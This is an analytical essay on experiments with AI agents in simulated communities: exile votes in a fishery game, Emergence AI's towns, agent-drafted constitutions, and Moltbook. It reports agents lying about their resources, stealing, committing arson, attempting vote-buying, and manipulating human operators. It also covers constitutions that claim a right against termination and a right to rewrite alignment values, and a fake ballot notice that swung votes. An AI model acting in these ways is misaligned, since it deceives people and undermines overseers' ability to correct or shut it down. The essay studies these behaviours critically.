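Without these changes, groups on the Fatal lake could usually see what to do and wouldn't vote for it. Their members proposed 118 laws that would have removed somebody at once, and passed two. (In a simulated town that Barkley (2026) describes in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, agents did vote to "kill" one of their number.)

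Self-preservation explains part of this. Agents almost always wrote their exile laws in general terms, such as "remove the newest members", and found out who would be exiled only when the checker ran the law. Under majority voting and without extended reasoning, agents voted for Fatal-lake exile bills they had written 66 percent of the time if the list of members to be exiled named only others, and 19 percent if it included them.

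However, members who would have kept their place rarely supported the bills either, although a purely selfish agent would have welcomed the removal of others. Rehm found that these members voted yes 18 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for those facing removal. Most of the 118 bills would have removed at least two members, and some of those bills may have looked excessive.

One of the two bills that passed also led to the only successful run in this condition. Luke, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, proposed an "emergency population cap" in a group that had let its fish stock run low. He promised a fair lottery in the code's comments, but the code had no random step and ranked members by how long they had been in the game. They had all started together, so it apparently kept the first name on the list, John. The ballot showed Kate, Jack, Emma and Luke himself as removed. Three of those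 four voted yes, and the bill passed three to two.

The group had acted very late. Luke's law applied only when the stock fell below 28, and half of a stock that small is too little to feed two agents indefinitely. If the group had removed one member while the lake was full, the other four could have stayed. In Rehm's wider data, all seven groups that removed their first member by round 3 succeeded, compared with one of the six that waited until round 6 or later. The numbers are small, and groups that act early may be better run in other ways.

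### The same law on different ballots

Exile laws passed more often if they would remove members only in a future crisis. The trial run of such a law removed nobody, so the ballot listed no victim. In the Fatal games decided by a vote, 34 percent of these laws passed, compared with 6 percent of those whose ballot named somebody. But these were different laws, proposed in different circumstances, so Rehm took a single law from one of the games and edited it.

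The law takes effect when the stock falls to a set threshold. It cuts everyone's catch to the minimum, then removes any agent whose last catch plus savings is less than 7. In the test, one agent had caught 5 and the others 7, so it was always clear which agent would be removed. Rehm set the threshold either just above the current stock, so that the law took effect at once and the ballot identified the agent to be removed, or far below it, so that the removal was deferred and the ballot listed no effects. Across all eight models, agents approved the law 8 percent of the time when the ballot identified the agent and 55 percent when the removal was deferred.

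Rehm also wrote a harmless counterpart to each version, which protected the same agent instead of removing it. These counterparts won 60 and 63 percent approval. Removing the agent therefore lowered approval by about 52 percentage points when the ballot named the victim, but by only 8 when the removal would happen later.

Most voters had noticed the removal, so inattention alone doesn't explain the result. The summary on the deferred ballot included it, and two-thirds of the voters who saw that summary mentioned it when they gave their reasons. When Rehm showed voters the full code instead, 80 percent mentioned it. Approval then fell from 74 to 35 percent for the deferred law and from 12 to 4 percent for the version with a named victim, so the gap remained.

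This comparison changes two things at once, the timing of the removal and whether the ballot gives a name. A follow-up experiment separated them:

| When the removal happens | Approval with no name on the ballot | Approval with the name on the ballot |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 15.0% | 9.3% |
| In a future crisis | 55.0% | 33.0% |

Timing has the larger effect, perhaps for good reason. A law that removes someone only if the fish stock falls to 10 may never remove anyone. Of the 66 deferred exile laws agents enacted in the games, only 24 were in runs where a member was later removed. An agent can reasonably reject an expulsion today and still accept a rule for emergencies.

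The effect of the name is harder to defend. For deferred removals, adding another agent's name lowered approval only from 56 to 51 percent, but adding the voter's own name lowered it from 54 to 15 percent. The law was equally likely to take effect either way, and the figures on the ballot already showed which agent was short of fish. Voters apparently did not realize they were the ones at risk until they saw their own names.

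This creates a difficulty for ballot designers. People generally want laws to be impersonal, and the United States Constitution forbids bills of attainder, which punish particular people without a trial. The checker turned general rules into lists of names, and members voted on those lists. Without the names, more of the laws would have passed, but some agents would have voted for their own removal without realising it.

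### A note about duty

Rehm ran another experiment to test how easily instructions could change a vote on exile. An agent called Alex had to vote to remove either itself or another agent, Blair, permanently. In the Fatal version, Alex read on the ballot that the lake could supply at most 364 units over twelve rounds, while five agents needed 420 and four needed 336.

Agents in Alex's position accepted their own removal 34 percent of the time when given no further instructions. When Rehm added a note in praise of communal duty, they accepted it 91 percent of the time. With a note to put their own survival first, they accepted it 2.5 percent of the time.

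Rehm describes this as the effect of a single sentence, but the note on duty is a short paragraph. Besides appealing to duty, it calls a willingness to pass such laws a virtue and promises that sacrifice "will be rewarded at the end of the game". Rehm accepts that the result is therefore an upper limit on the effect of framing. It would be unsurprising if a model trained to follow instructions did what the note recommended. The result is still a reason to doubt that such a vote is the agent's own opinion, since an operator could add a similar note to an agent's instructions without telling the other members.

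Approval for removing Blair fell by 28 points when a note said that removal required a documented offence, public evidence and a prior warning, none of which existed. It fell by only 10 points when a note said that the removed agent would not survive long. In every condition, more than 90 percent of voters said they saw a moral cost, but this is only weak evidence that they were troubled by it, because each ballot asked them whether they saw one.

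### What five agents can show

The fishery is useful for comparing ballots because an experimenter can hold the lake, the law and the voters fixed and change one line of text, which no real community would allow. But it is a poor guide to how often agents would expel one another in other settings. Groups that ruined a lake were able to keep a house clean, even though the underlying mathematics was the same, so a vote on expelling a member from a forum or a company might go quite differently.

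In each of Rehm's runs, one model played all five members and also wrote the summaries they voted on. Five copies of a model are likely to misread a law in the same way. A real community would probably contain several models belonging to different operators, and the mix can affect whether the fishery survives. Curvo and colleagues found that four DeepSeek-V3 agents could persuade one GPT-4o-mini agent to fish less and save the lake. With three DeepSeek-V3 agents and two GPT-4o-mini agents, the lake collapsed in two of three runs because the first month's catch had already done too much damage.

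The fishery also leaves out much of what makes government difficult. Its members have fixed names and one vote each, so nobody can open extra accounts or return from exile under a new name. The game includes no people whose interests the laws could harm. Apart from the dictator version, all members have the same powers, whereas *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* points out that in real commons some users often have far more control than others over both the resource and the rules. The game also lasts only twelve rounds, while some of the irrigation systems and pastures in Ostrom's study lasted for centuries.

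The finding most likely to apply elsewhere is that whoever prepares the ballot has power over the result. In an exploratory test, Rehm searched for a message that would make Qwen 3.5 Flash vote to remove a member from an abundant lake, where removal helps nobody. The most effective message was a fake official correction claiming that fish had run short, that the member had agreed to go and that it would receive support afterwards. Votes for removal rose from 3 in 40 to 37 in 40. LambdaMOO's wizards could always overrule the players, but they had to do it openly. The owner of an agent platform could influence a vote without overruling it, by writing the notice that appears above the ballot.

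## Emergence World: five simulated towns that voted on their own rules

Members of the fishery had one resource to argue about over twelve rounds, while agents in simulated towns have homes, jobs, money and neighbours, and more time to make friends and enemies. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) credits Smallville, which Stanford researchers built in 2023, with pioneering the genre. Smallville's agents kept a running record of events, scored each memory for importance and periodically drew broader conclusions from what they remembered. This was enough to form believable relationships over a few simulated days. In 2024 Altera AI's Project Sid put far larger populations into the video game Minecraft for four hours, or twelve days of game time. Its agents took up specialised roles, managed resources together and spread cultural norms, including religion. *Emergence World*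 classes the rules in both worlds as soft norms, whereas a vote in its own towns could permanently change the world and even delete a member.

Researchers at Emergence AI, a New York company, published a study in May 2026 comparing five simulated towns that were identical except for the language models that ran the residents.

### Life in a town

Each town had ten agents, more than 40 places, and a clock and weather that followed New York's. A full run lasted fifteen days. Agents acted through more than 120 tools, some of which worked only in certain places. For example, an agent had to go to the town hall to propose a law or vote on one. Every town had the same ten characters, with the same names and jobs. Four towns each ran on a single model. In the fifth, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast ran three agents each, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5-mini ran two each.

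The agents had three kinds of persistent memory. Episodic memory was an automatic log of what an agent had seen, said and done, which it could search. A diary held the agent's own summaries. The third kind recorded relationships. An agent could label any other agent with one of twenty terms, such as collaborator, rival or romantic partner, and the software stored the label with a level of trust and a history of their dealings. A grudge could last for days because the software added these relationships to the model's prompt before every turn, sorted into groups from "close bonds" to "tensions".

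Agents constantly lost energy and died if it ran out. They recharged by spending a currency called ComputeCredits, and each agent started with three credits. To earn more, an agent had to present its recent achievements at a regular contest, where the other agents voted on who deserved a grant. It could also ask a neighbour for a gift or steal up to ten credits at a time.

A proposal passed if 70 percent of the agents supported it. Its author automatically counted as a supporter, so a proposal in a full town needed six more votes. Agents could vote to amend the constitution, redistribute credits, add a tool, admit a new agent or delete an existing one. An administrator, another language model that the residents could not see, then carried out the decision.

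Emergence AI wrote the first five articles of the constitution. One of them lets agents rename, copy or redefine themselves. Unless the agents agree otherwise, every later version is responsible for what the earlier ones did, including any debts they owed.

Theft, violence and arson were illegal but possible. Victims could file a complaint at the police station, and the agents could vote for a sanction. The agents' instructions discouraged crime only weakly. Each agent had to maintain an influence score, and the instructions listed punching and intimidation among the ways to raise it before adding that physical violence was criminal. The instructions for the arson tool described arson as an extreme criminal act, to be used only "if your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". One agent, Flora, had a role that encouraged it to "destabilize rivals", and another, Blackbox, had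 instructions to take what it could. The crime figures therefore partly measure how each model dealt with contradictory instructions.

### Five outcomes

| Town | Alive at the end | Recorded crimes | Voting | New articles in the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour | 32 |
| Gemini | 10 | 683 | Moderate number of votes, 55–85% in favour | 12 |
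| Grok | 0 | 183 | Few proposals, high approval | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | Proposals but no votes | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 237 or 352 | Most votes of any town, close to 55% in favour | 15 |

The figures for survival, voting and the constitution come from Akkil and colleagues, as do the crime total of zero for the Claude town and the lower of the two crime totals for the mixed town. The other crime totals come from Emergence AI's blog post, *Emergence World*. Neither source explains the difference of 115 crimes between their totals for the mixed town. The post also puts approval in the Grok and mixed towns between 55 and 85 percent, a range that Akkil and colleagues consider healthy, while the paper describes approval as high in the Grok town and close to gridlock in the mixed town. Press reports added other errors. For example, Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*,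 treated all 332 votes in the Claude town as votes in favour.

In the Grok town, Blackbox punched Anchor within hours of the start, and Anchor hit back at once. Just over an hour later, Flora threatened Anchor and stole its credits. The retaliation continued until the whole population was dead, within four days. The agents also made about 25 explicit offers to buy votes, but almost none went through. Across all five towns, only two confirmed deals appear in the records: a swap of votes in the Grok town and a payment in the mixed town that the recipient returned.

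The GPT-5-mini town had almost no crime, but all its agents died within seven days because they failed to do what was needed to survive. In the Gemini town, crime rose throughout the run and nobody died. An agent could die only by running out of energy or losing a vote, so violence could cause death only indirectly. A town's crime total is therefore a poor guide to whether it could keep its agents alive.

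The Gemini agents also declared the most relationships, 43 of a possible 90 (each of the ten agents could label nine others). The Claude agents labelled about a third of the possible pairs but used only five of the twenty terms, while the mixed town used twelve.

### Ninety-eight percent agreement

The Claude town's agents passed twelve measures on the first day, and by the end they had added more articles to their constitution than the other four towns put together. This does not necessarily mean the town was the best governed of the five. Akkil and colleagues treat approval above 85 percent as a sign of rubber-stamping, and Emergence AI concedes in its post that meaningful dissent was largely absent.

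A tally of votes doesn't show whether members discussed and revised a bill before voting or approved whatever they saw. To tell the difference, one would need to know how often an objection changed a bill. The town hall's software let agents comment on proposals and proposers revise them, so it should be possible to count these changes, but Akkil and colleagues don't report the number.

The voting rule may also have hidden some disagreement. A bill passed automatically once six agents had joined its author, and the town averaged 5.7 votes per proposal, so the record usually leaves out about three of the ten members. Because the threshold was a share of all agents, staying away from the town hall had the same effect as voting against a bill. Still, if opposition had been common, more of it would probably have appeared in the votes cast.

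It's more likely that the agents really did agree, which is unsurprising when one model is playing all ten. Their instructions told them not to "simply vote 'for' everything". Other instructions had more obvious effects. Emergence AI wrote in Flora's role that doing nothing should be expensive and that Flora should push for taxes. One of Flora's first successful bills was a tax on inaction, so the idea for that law came from Emergence AI.

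The Claude town also had the most confirmed lies. In 18 messages, an agent told a neighbour that it had no credits and would soon shut down, when the town's ledger showed that it still had some. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 12 deceptive messages of all kinds in the mixed town, 5 in the Gemini town and 4 in the Grok town. These counts overstate the number of separate lies, since a lie sent to five neighbours counts five times. They may also miss some lies, especially in the Gemini town, where the model used to detect them came from the same family as the residents. None of the lies affected the crime totals, because Akkil and colleagues count only successful punches, thefts and arsons as crimes, even though they list deception among the towns' prohibitions.

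### How Mira came to vote for its own removal

Emergence AI's post describes an agent called Mira that cast the decisive vote to delete itself, but does not name the town. Huxiu's *AI社会实验* (2026), an account in the Chinese business press, places the episode in the mixed town and says that Mira and its ally Flora both ran on Gemini. This fits the run reported in the paper, where the mixed town lost seven agents. The Gemini town lost none in that run, so Mira cannot have been deleted there.

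Mira's job in the mixed town was to run social experiments on the other residents, and Flora's was to control the flow of resources. According to Huxiu, the two formed an alliance, took power and burned down public institutions. Flora set fire to three buildings on day 4 and twelve on day 12. Akkil and colleagues give Flora's total as 56 in their account of the episode but as 28 in their table of violations. Together, Flora and Mira committed 216 of the 237 violations in the paper's count, or 91 percent.

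Nothing in the simulation automatically stopped agents from breaking the town's laws. Flora could keep using the arson tool however many buildings it had burned. The other agents could stop an arsonist permanently only by gathering enough votes to delete it. A fire at the town hall could delay that vote, because agents could vote only there and a burning building stayed closed for four hours.

Eventually the alliance broke down, and a proposal to remove Mira came to a vote. Mira voted for its own removal and wrote in its diary that this was "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". Emergence AI calls the vote voluntary self-termination and "a milestone for multi-agent research". Huxiu compares it to Albert Camus's question of whether life is worth living.

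The voting rule suggests a less philosophical reading of Mira's vote. For one more vote to bring the total to 70 percent, at least two-thirds of the other agents, or six of the other nine in a full town, must already have supported the removal. The town was therefore one vote short of expelling its second most frequent offender when Mira voted.

Mira's diary is weak evidence of why it voted that way, since a model instructed to keep a journal and reflect on its deepest beliefs will tend to write something profound. In Rehm's fishery, a short note in the instructions was enough to swing agents' votes on their own removal. Two weeks of diaries, memories and relationships could plausibly have a similar effect.

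Emergence AI reports that Mira also treated the human operators as test subjects, posting messages on the town billboard to see whether the messages could manipulate what people thought. This extended its assigned job, but its role description didn't mention humans.

Crime in the mixed town later levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the behaviour had reached saturation or that the population had developed some restraint. A simpler explanation is that seven of the ten agents were dead, according to the company's post.

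### The member who never arrived

The three survivors tried to rebuild their numbers by proposing a new agent called Lux, which would audit how the town used its resources. The town hall marked the proposal as implemented, but Lux never appeared. The survivors had adopted a welcome protocol for Lux, and the two Claude agents, Kade and Lovely, had published a letter telling it that its arrival would change everything.

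Like LambdaMOO's voters, the agents depended on whoever ran the software to carry out their decisions. Here the administrator apparently recorded a success without creating anybody. Akkil and colleagues count a resident's claim about Lux as misinformation because Lux did not exist. That seems harsh if the resident relied on the town hall's record.

### The same model among different neighbours

Akkil and colleagues argue that an agent's conduct depends partly on the population around it, so testing a model alone cannot show that it will be safe in company. They call the effect normative drift. Their evidence is a comparison of each model's violations in its own town and in the mixed one:

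| Model | Violations per 100 actions in its own town | Violations per 100 actions in the mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0.04 |

The Claude result received the most attention, but it rests on three actions by one agent. Kade committed no violations in 1,826 actions in the Claude town. In the mixed town, Flora burned down Kade's home and burned the library twice. On day 10 Kade threatened Flora and then stole from it twice. Kade's other 4,119 actions there included no violations, and Lovely, which ran on the same model, committed none.

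Emergence AI takes this as a sign that peaceful agents may pick up bad habits from neighbours they have to compete with, and Huxiu writes that the Claude agents learned to steal to survive. Kade's record looks more like revenge, since an agent that had adopted theft as a norm would presumably have robbed bystanders too. Nobody burned Kade's home in the Claude town, so we can't tell from the study whether it would have retaliated there. It is still useful for someone deploying an agent to know that provocation can bring out behaviour that never appears among peaceful neighbours.

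Grok's change was much larger, a fall of about nine-tenths. Akkil and colleagues attribute it to restraint by a law-abiding majority. This is plausible, partly because violence in the Grok town spread through retaliation, and an agent with fewer violent neighbours has less to retaliate against. But the two towns also differed in which characters ran on Grok. Anchor and Flora, which were heavily involved in the first day's fighting in the Grok town, ran on Gemini in the mixed town. The three characters that still ran on Grok may have had less violent roles.

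Akkil and colleagues reply that violations depend more on the model than on the role. Kade's violation rate, for instance, was 3.6 percent in the Grok town and 0.07 percent on Claude in the mixed town. This is good evidence that the model matters, but it does not rule out an effect of roles or personal history. The three Gemini agents in the mixed town shared a model and neighbours, yet their rates ranged from 0.6 percent for Anchor to 7.8 percent for Flora. A better test would compare each character on the same model in both towns, over many runs.

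Some relationships in the mixed town didn't lead to crime. Lovely placed 47 bricks in a monument to dead agents and, on day 12, published a statistical analysis of 2,110 logged actions. The analysis cited four earlier papers by residents, including one by Kade, and made four predictions to be checked later. It may have been poor, and Akkil and colleagues don't vouch for its figures, but it built on another resident's earlier work, which requires a shared record that lasts beyond a single conversation.

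### One published run per town

Emergence AI ran each town several times and published one representative run of each. Akkil and colleagues say the general outcome was consistent across repeats, but they don't report the number of repeats or how much the numbers varied. The ten agents in a town react to one another, so they don't count as ten independent tests of a model. For example, one early punch in the Grok town could have led to much of what followed. Akkil and colleagues make no statistical claims about which model is best, although many headline writers did.

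The company also built the platform, wrote the instructions, chose the runs to publish and graded the results. Its grades do not always follow its definitions. It defines collapse as a fall below half of the starting population before the end of the run. Three of the five towns met that definition, but the company labeled only the Grok town as collapsed. It called the mixed town complex and the GPT-5-mini town dysfunctional, though it defines a dysfunctional town as one with an intact population.

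The choice of models is another limitation. Emergence AI used cheaper versions to save money on running ten agents for two weeks, and it ran Grok with reasoning switched off. Extended reasoning helped some groups in Rehm's fishery, so it might have changed the outcome in the Grok town. On the project's GitHub page, *Emergence World*, Emergence AI announced a second season with Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT 5.4 and a reasoning version of Grok 4.2.

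Outsiders could settle some of these questions from the logs, for example by checking who voted to remove Mira and whether the Claude agents ever changed a bill after an objection. The May paper says the company is releasing the logs, but a June copy of the GitHub page still listed the complete record of the agents' actions as "coming soon".

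## What AI agents put in a constitution

Emergence AI wrote the first five articles for its towns, and the residents amended them while trying to stay alive. In April 2026, Ricaud and Galushko ran 40 constitutional assemblies in which agents drafted, from scratch, a bill of rights for an imaginary nation of AI agents (*Can AI agents make law?*, 2026). None of the drafts took effect, so they show only what agents write when asked for a constitution.

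### One model in every seat

Each assembly had a Secretary, who was supposed to be neutral, and five debaters. A Libertarian and a Communitarian held opposing views on whether rights come with duties. The other three were a Pragmatist, an Idealist and a Digital Rights Expert, who could search four documents on digital rights. A single model played all of them. Half of the sessions had a sixth debater, the Sovereign Architect or Hegemon, an authoritarian who could consult three texts on authoritarian constitutions.

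The debate had five phases:

1. Each debater writes three or four articles without seeing anyone else's. The Secretary pools them, removes duplicates and hides the authors' names.
2. Each debater comments on the pool, and the Secretary summarises where they agree and disagree.
3. Each debater reads the summary and makes a final argument.
4. The Secretary drafts the constitution from the summary and the final arguments, in two to four articles of three to five points each.
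5. The debaters vote for or against every point and give reasons.

Ricaud and Galushko split the text from the fourth phase into 627 clauses for analysis. The votes came too late to remove anything from that text.

The debates used one model from each of six families: DeepSeek, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, Google's Gemini, Mistral, Z-AI's GLM and Elephant Alpha, whose developer is undisclosed. The first four models ran eight sessions each and the other two ran four each. People could enter the agents' world in only half of the sessions, and the briefs for the two conditions differ by one word, "can" or "cannot". Both briefs require the debaters to cover agents' negative rights (freedom from interference), positive rights (entitlements to something), protections for vulnerable groups, obligations and red lines.

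### Provisions that nearly every draft shares

Ricaud and Galushko call eight provisions a universal floor. They include freedom from arbitrary termination, due process, self-determination, safeguards for vulnerable agents, a guaranteed minimum of computing resources and a ban on "consciousness subjugation". More clauses deal with ending an agent than with any other act: 86, from 38 of the 40 sessions. Most drafts also protect the integrity of an agent's identity. In 35 sessions the agents required consent for modification, which in some clauses includes rewriting an agent's values or merging it with another agent.

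Many clauses are human law with the nouns changed:

| Clause in a draft | Closest human law |
|---|---|
| Nobody may deny an AI its rights "on the basis of architecture, origin, purpose, or learning style" | Equal protection, with its list of prohibited grounds |
| "Agents shall have a defined grace period for learning and adaptation" | Reduced responsibility of minors |
| "All agents shall contribute a baseline voluntary share of idle compute" to a common pool | Taxation |

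The last one's drafter doesn't seem to have decided whether it was a tax or a gift. The grace period has a subtler problem, because an agent that gets a new model every few months could claim to be a beginner forever, whereas a child stops being excused at a known age.

Some families wrote more about governance, and others more about red lines or dealings with people. They also differed in how much their debaters disagreed. The Libertarian voted against 37 percent of points when Gemini played it and against none when Elephant did. The Hegemon voted against 94 percent of points when Z-AI's model played it, but for every point when Mistral or Elephant did. Those last two Hegemons had been cooperative since their first proposals, so they had never played the part, rather than playing it and then giving in to pressure.

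### Who shaped the text

Drafts from sessions with a Hegemon, even a more combative one, covered the same themes in about the same proportions as drafts from sessions without one. Ricaud and Galushko point out that one vote in six can't defeat anything, but they analysed the text from before the vote, so voting can't explain the similarity. The Hegemon supplied about 7 percent of the clauses they could trace to a debater, despite being absent from half the sessions, so where it was present it contributed about as much as most of the others. A comparison by theme could miss its influence, because a clause that concentrates power and a clause that divides it might both count as governance.

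The Digital Rights Expert supplied 36 percent of the traceable clauses, compared with about 15 percent for each of the other regular debaters. Ricaud and Galushko attribute this to the order of the proposals. The software loaded the debaters alphabetically by file name, so the expert's proposals came first on the Secretary's list in all 40 sessions. That explanation is plausible, but the expert was also the only regular debater with documents to search, and the order never changed, so the two effects can't be separated. If the order did matter, the effect was similar to that in Rehm's fishery, where much depended on whoever prepared the ballot. The Secretary also misreported some of the votes.

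Ricaud and Galushko tested what the debate added by having two newer models redraft each constitution twice, once from the opening proposals alone and once from the later debate. The debate shifted the emphasis slightly. For instance, clauses on non-discrimination rose from 4.2 to 6.9 percent of the total, while those on transparency fell from 14.3 to 11.5 percent. In the original sessions, the final clauses were no more novel than the opening proposals.

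In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Phan Xuan compared rules that agents had agreed on among themselves with rules found by an outside evolutionary search. Over 180 simulation runs, the rules from the outside search did significantly better where agents had to act collectively, but neither kind helped in two-party trading.

### Measuring how new a clause is

Ricaud and Galushko wanted to find the clauses with no precedent in human law without relying on their own impressions. They used an embedding model, which turns a passage into a long list of numbers so that passages with similar content and wording get similar lists. For each clause they found the five most similar passages in a collection of human law and calculated

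distance = average of (1 − cosine similarity) over those five passages.

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists point in exactly the same direction. If a clause's five nearest passages have similarities of 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6, its distance is 0.28.

They did this for two collections. The first held 187 national constitutions and three human-rights texts, and the second held five instruments on digital rights and AI, including the EU's AI Act and General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). They also scored each collection against itself to learn how much human laws normally differ from one another.

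Equality clauses were closest to human law, and clauses on shared resources and collective obligations were farthest from it. Only one of the 627 clauses was extreme compared with both collections. It caps self-copying at 2 percent of an agent's daily computing allowance and requires at least 70 percent of the agents designated as "resource-stewards" to approve anything beyond routine maintenance.

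The clause that scored as most novel in the study is a quota with a licence attached. Ricaud and Galushko acknowledge that vocabulary affects the distance measure as much as ideas do, so a fishing licence rewritten in data-centre jargon would probably score as novel too. The measure is good for picking out clauses worth reading, but someone has to read them to judge whether the ideas are new.

### Borrowed doctrines

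Ricaud and Galushko read the clauses on four topics closely and found that the agents kept applying familiar legal ideas to situations those ideas no longer fit.

Human constitutions do not address rewriting one's own mind, which the agents mostly treated as a kind of learning. Of 49 clauses on self-modification, 41 make it a right and none bans it. GPT-OSS gave agents the right to modify their "value-alignment parameters", the settings meant to keep their goals acceptable to others. No draft defines where learning from experience stops and replacing one's objectives begins. The difference matters to the other members, who may have admitted an agent because of its objectives at the time.

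Several drafts require an agent's consent before anyone restores it to an earlier saved state, but no clause covers whether that consent still binds anyone afterwards. The requirement is modelled on medical consent, which assumes that the patient who signs the form is also the one who wakes up after the procedure. If an agent agrees on Friday to be restored to its Monday state, the restored agent won't remember agreeing and may object, while the agent that agreed no longer exists and can't change its mind. If the agent agrees to be copied instead, both copies could claim the original's rights and deny its debts. Emergence AI had dealt with part of this problem in its founding articles, which made later versions of an agent liable for the debts of earlier ones.

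The clauses on termination are the hardest to excuse, because human law offers a complete procedure to copy. Only 18 of the 86 specify who may terminate an agent. Another 27 require due process or something like it without naming anyone to provide it. LambdaMOO's members had the same problem when they wanted to punish Mr. Bungle and had no court. The format is partly to blame, as Ricaud and Galushko accept. An assembly limited to 20 points for an entire bill of rights could hardly use five of them on the composition of a tribunal.

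They conclude that the agents are good at recombining legal ideas but poor at working out how a new situation changes those ideas. They link this to *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026), which argues that language models have mastered induction (finding patterns in data) and are rapidly mastering deduction (drawing conclusions from premises), but lack a mechanism for abduction (proposing a new idea that would explain a puzzle). In law, abduction would mean noticing that consent presupposes a continuing self and proposing something to replace it.

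The drafts fit this theory but only weakly support it. None of the six models was among the strongest available in April 2026, and no human lawyers worked from the same brief. Human drafters also copy one another's constitutions, and they might have missed the problem with consent too. It would be easy to ask a model directly whether an agent's consent survives a rollback. A good answer would suggest that the assemblies did not address the problem more because of the brief than because of a limit on what models can think of.

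### The missing humans

Provisions about people appeared in 13 of the 40 drafts. Nine of those drafts came from the 20 sessions in which people could enter the agents' world, and four from the 20 in which they couldn't. With so few sessions, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in six. The more striking result is that 11 of the 20 assemblies that knew people could enter wrote no clauses about them. Gemini and Mistral models wrote 27 of the 33 clauses that mention humans.

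Ricaud and Galushko suggest that this may reveal a blind spot in how developers have trained the models. Their simpler explanation is that the brief was to set out the rights and obligations of AI agents, with people as visitors at most. National constitutions also contain little about tourists. But in any real agent community, the people treated as visitors would own the computers, and some of them would never have agreed to be involved.

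In either case, anyone who asks agents to write rules and wants those rules to make agents answerable to people should say so in the instructions. Ricaud and Galushko didn't test such an instruction, and it might not be enough. Agents that demanded due process without naming a judge could also promise accountability to humans without saying which humans, or what those humans could do about a violation.

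### What the drafts are evidence of

The universal floor includes continued existence, an intact memory and a supply of computing power, but it may not be a list of what agents want. If models wanted these things, they should give up something else to protect them. *Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) tested this with a game in which a model picks a number from 1 to 3 and scores that many points. In most versions, picking 3 also brought a penalty such as shutdown, deletion or reduced computing capacity, at a severity from 0 to 10. A model that cared about the penalty should give up the extra point once the penalty became severe enough. Mikaelson and colleagues tested eight models on six consequences, one of them a reward of free time, and found meaningfully coherent preferences in only 5 of the 48 combinations and no trade-off at all in 26. The models may have worked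 out that the penalties would not be carried out.

Models have some stable preferences. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose, and found that the models tended to avoid tedious work and questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. These preferences were stronger and more consistent in more capable models. But they concern kinds of work, so they don't show that a model wants a right to life. The ban on subjugating consciousness is even odder, because several open-weight models denied being sentient when *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience* (2026) asked them.

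Training text explains more of what is in the drafts. Mistral reproduced the GDPR's definition of consent almost word for word, although the GDPR wasn't among the documents the debaters could search. Text about AI also affects how a model behaves when it plays one. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe an AI assistant as a character that the model assembles partly from people and fictional machines in its training text. When they gave Claude Opus 4 the start of a sentence about its secret goal, it filled in making paperclips, a stock example from writing about rogue AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained small models from scratch to test the influence of such text. When invented documents in which AIs behaved well made up about 1 percent of the training text, the models chose harmful options, such as avoiding shutdown,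 9 percent of the time instead of 45 percent. A model asked to speak for an AI nation can draw on the many machines in science fiction that demand their freedom.

The brief and the personas probably account for most of the rest. The debaters were told to write rights and protections for vulnerable groups, so it's no surprise that they did. The role a model is given also matters. In *Consciousness Cluster*, researchers trained GPT-4.1, which normally denies being conscious, to claim that it was. It then objected to shutdown and surveillance and asked for more autonomy, though the training examples included none of this. Telling the original model to act as if it were conscious had a much stronger effect in the same direction. The assemblies' brief didn't mention consciousness, but it made the agents citizens of a nation.

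Agreement among five debaters also does not count as five opinions. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) reports that all eight models tested gave similar answers while playing different people. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) cites earlier research in which simulated partisans drifted towards the underlying model's position, whatever persona they had. The differences between model families are more informative because all six families worked from the same briefs. Gemini wrote about humans more often than the others did, though this could reflect its training text as easily as a preference.

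As a control, the same assemblies could draft a constitution for a nation of ghosts, with the same required headings. If those drafts protected ghosts from arbitrary exorcism, comparable protections for AI agents would not be good evidence that language models fear for themselves.

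## Moltbook: who the members were

The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook, an internet forum for AI agents, on 28 January 2026. Agents post, comment and vote in topic forums called submolts, much as people do on Reddit. Officially, people may only read. Within days, agents appeared to be debating their own consciousness and founding a religion. Judging whether agents did any of this by themselves requires knowing who was posting. The researchers who ran the constitutional assemblies knew which model played each debater and what they had told it to do, but on Moltbook each owner knew this only about their own agents.

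### How an agent joined and came back

Most members ran on OpenClaw, a free, open-source program by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger. It runs on the owner's computer, relies on an outside language model such as Claude or DeepSeek, and takes orders through messaging apps. The programmer Simon Willison explained on his blog that an owner signed an agent up by sending it a link to a file on Moltbook's website. The agent then followed the file's instructions for registering an account and reading and writing posts.

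OpenClaw also has a timer, called the heartbeat, that wakes an agent at intervals to work through a list of standing instructions. Moltbook's file set a minimum of four hours between visits, though Schlicht spoke of agents checking in every half hour or so. Owners can choose the interval. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) used a 20-minute interval and a seven-step routine that started with replies to any comments on the agent's posts.

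An agent's character is stored in text files that its owner can write and edit. *When Agents Talk* (2026) names the main ones as SOUL.md, HEARTBEAT.md and MEMORY.md, which hold the agent's beliefs, personality, posting rules and persistent memory. Because these files are separate from the model, an owner can switch from Claude to DeepSeek and the agent will stay the same in most ways other members would notice, including its name, opinions and old quarrels. Its behaviour may still change, as happened when Emergence AI ran the character Kade on different models.

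### Three checks at the door

When an agent registers, Moltbook issues it an API key, a secret code that works like a password and that the agent sends with every request to the site. A valid key doesn't prove that the sender is an agent. Reece Rogers, a reporter for *Wired*, posted on the site himself by imitating an agent's requests.

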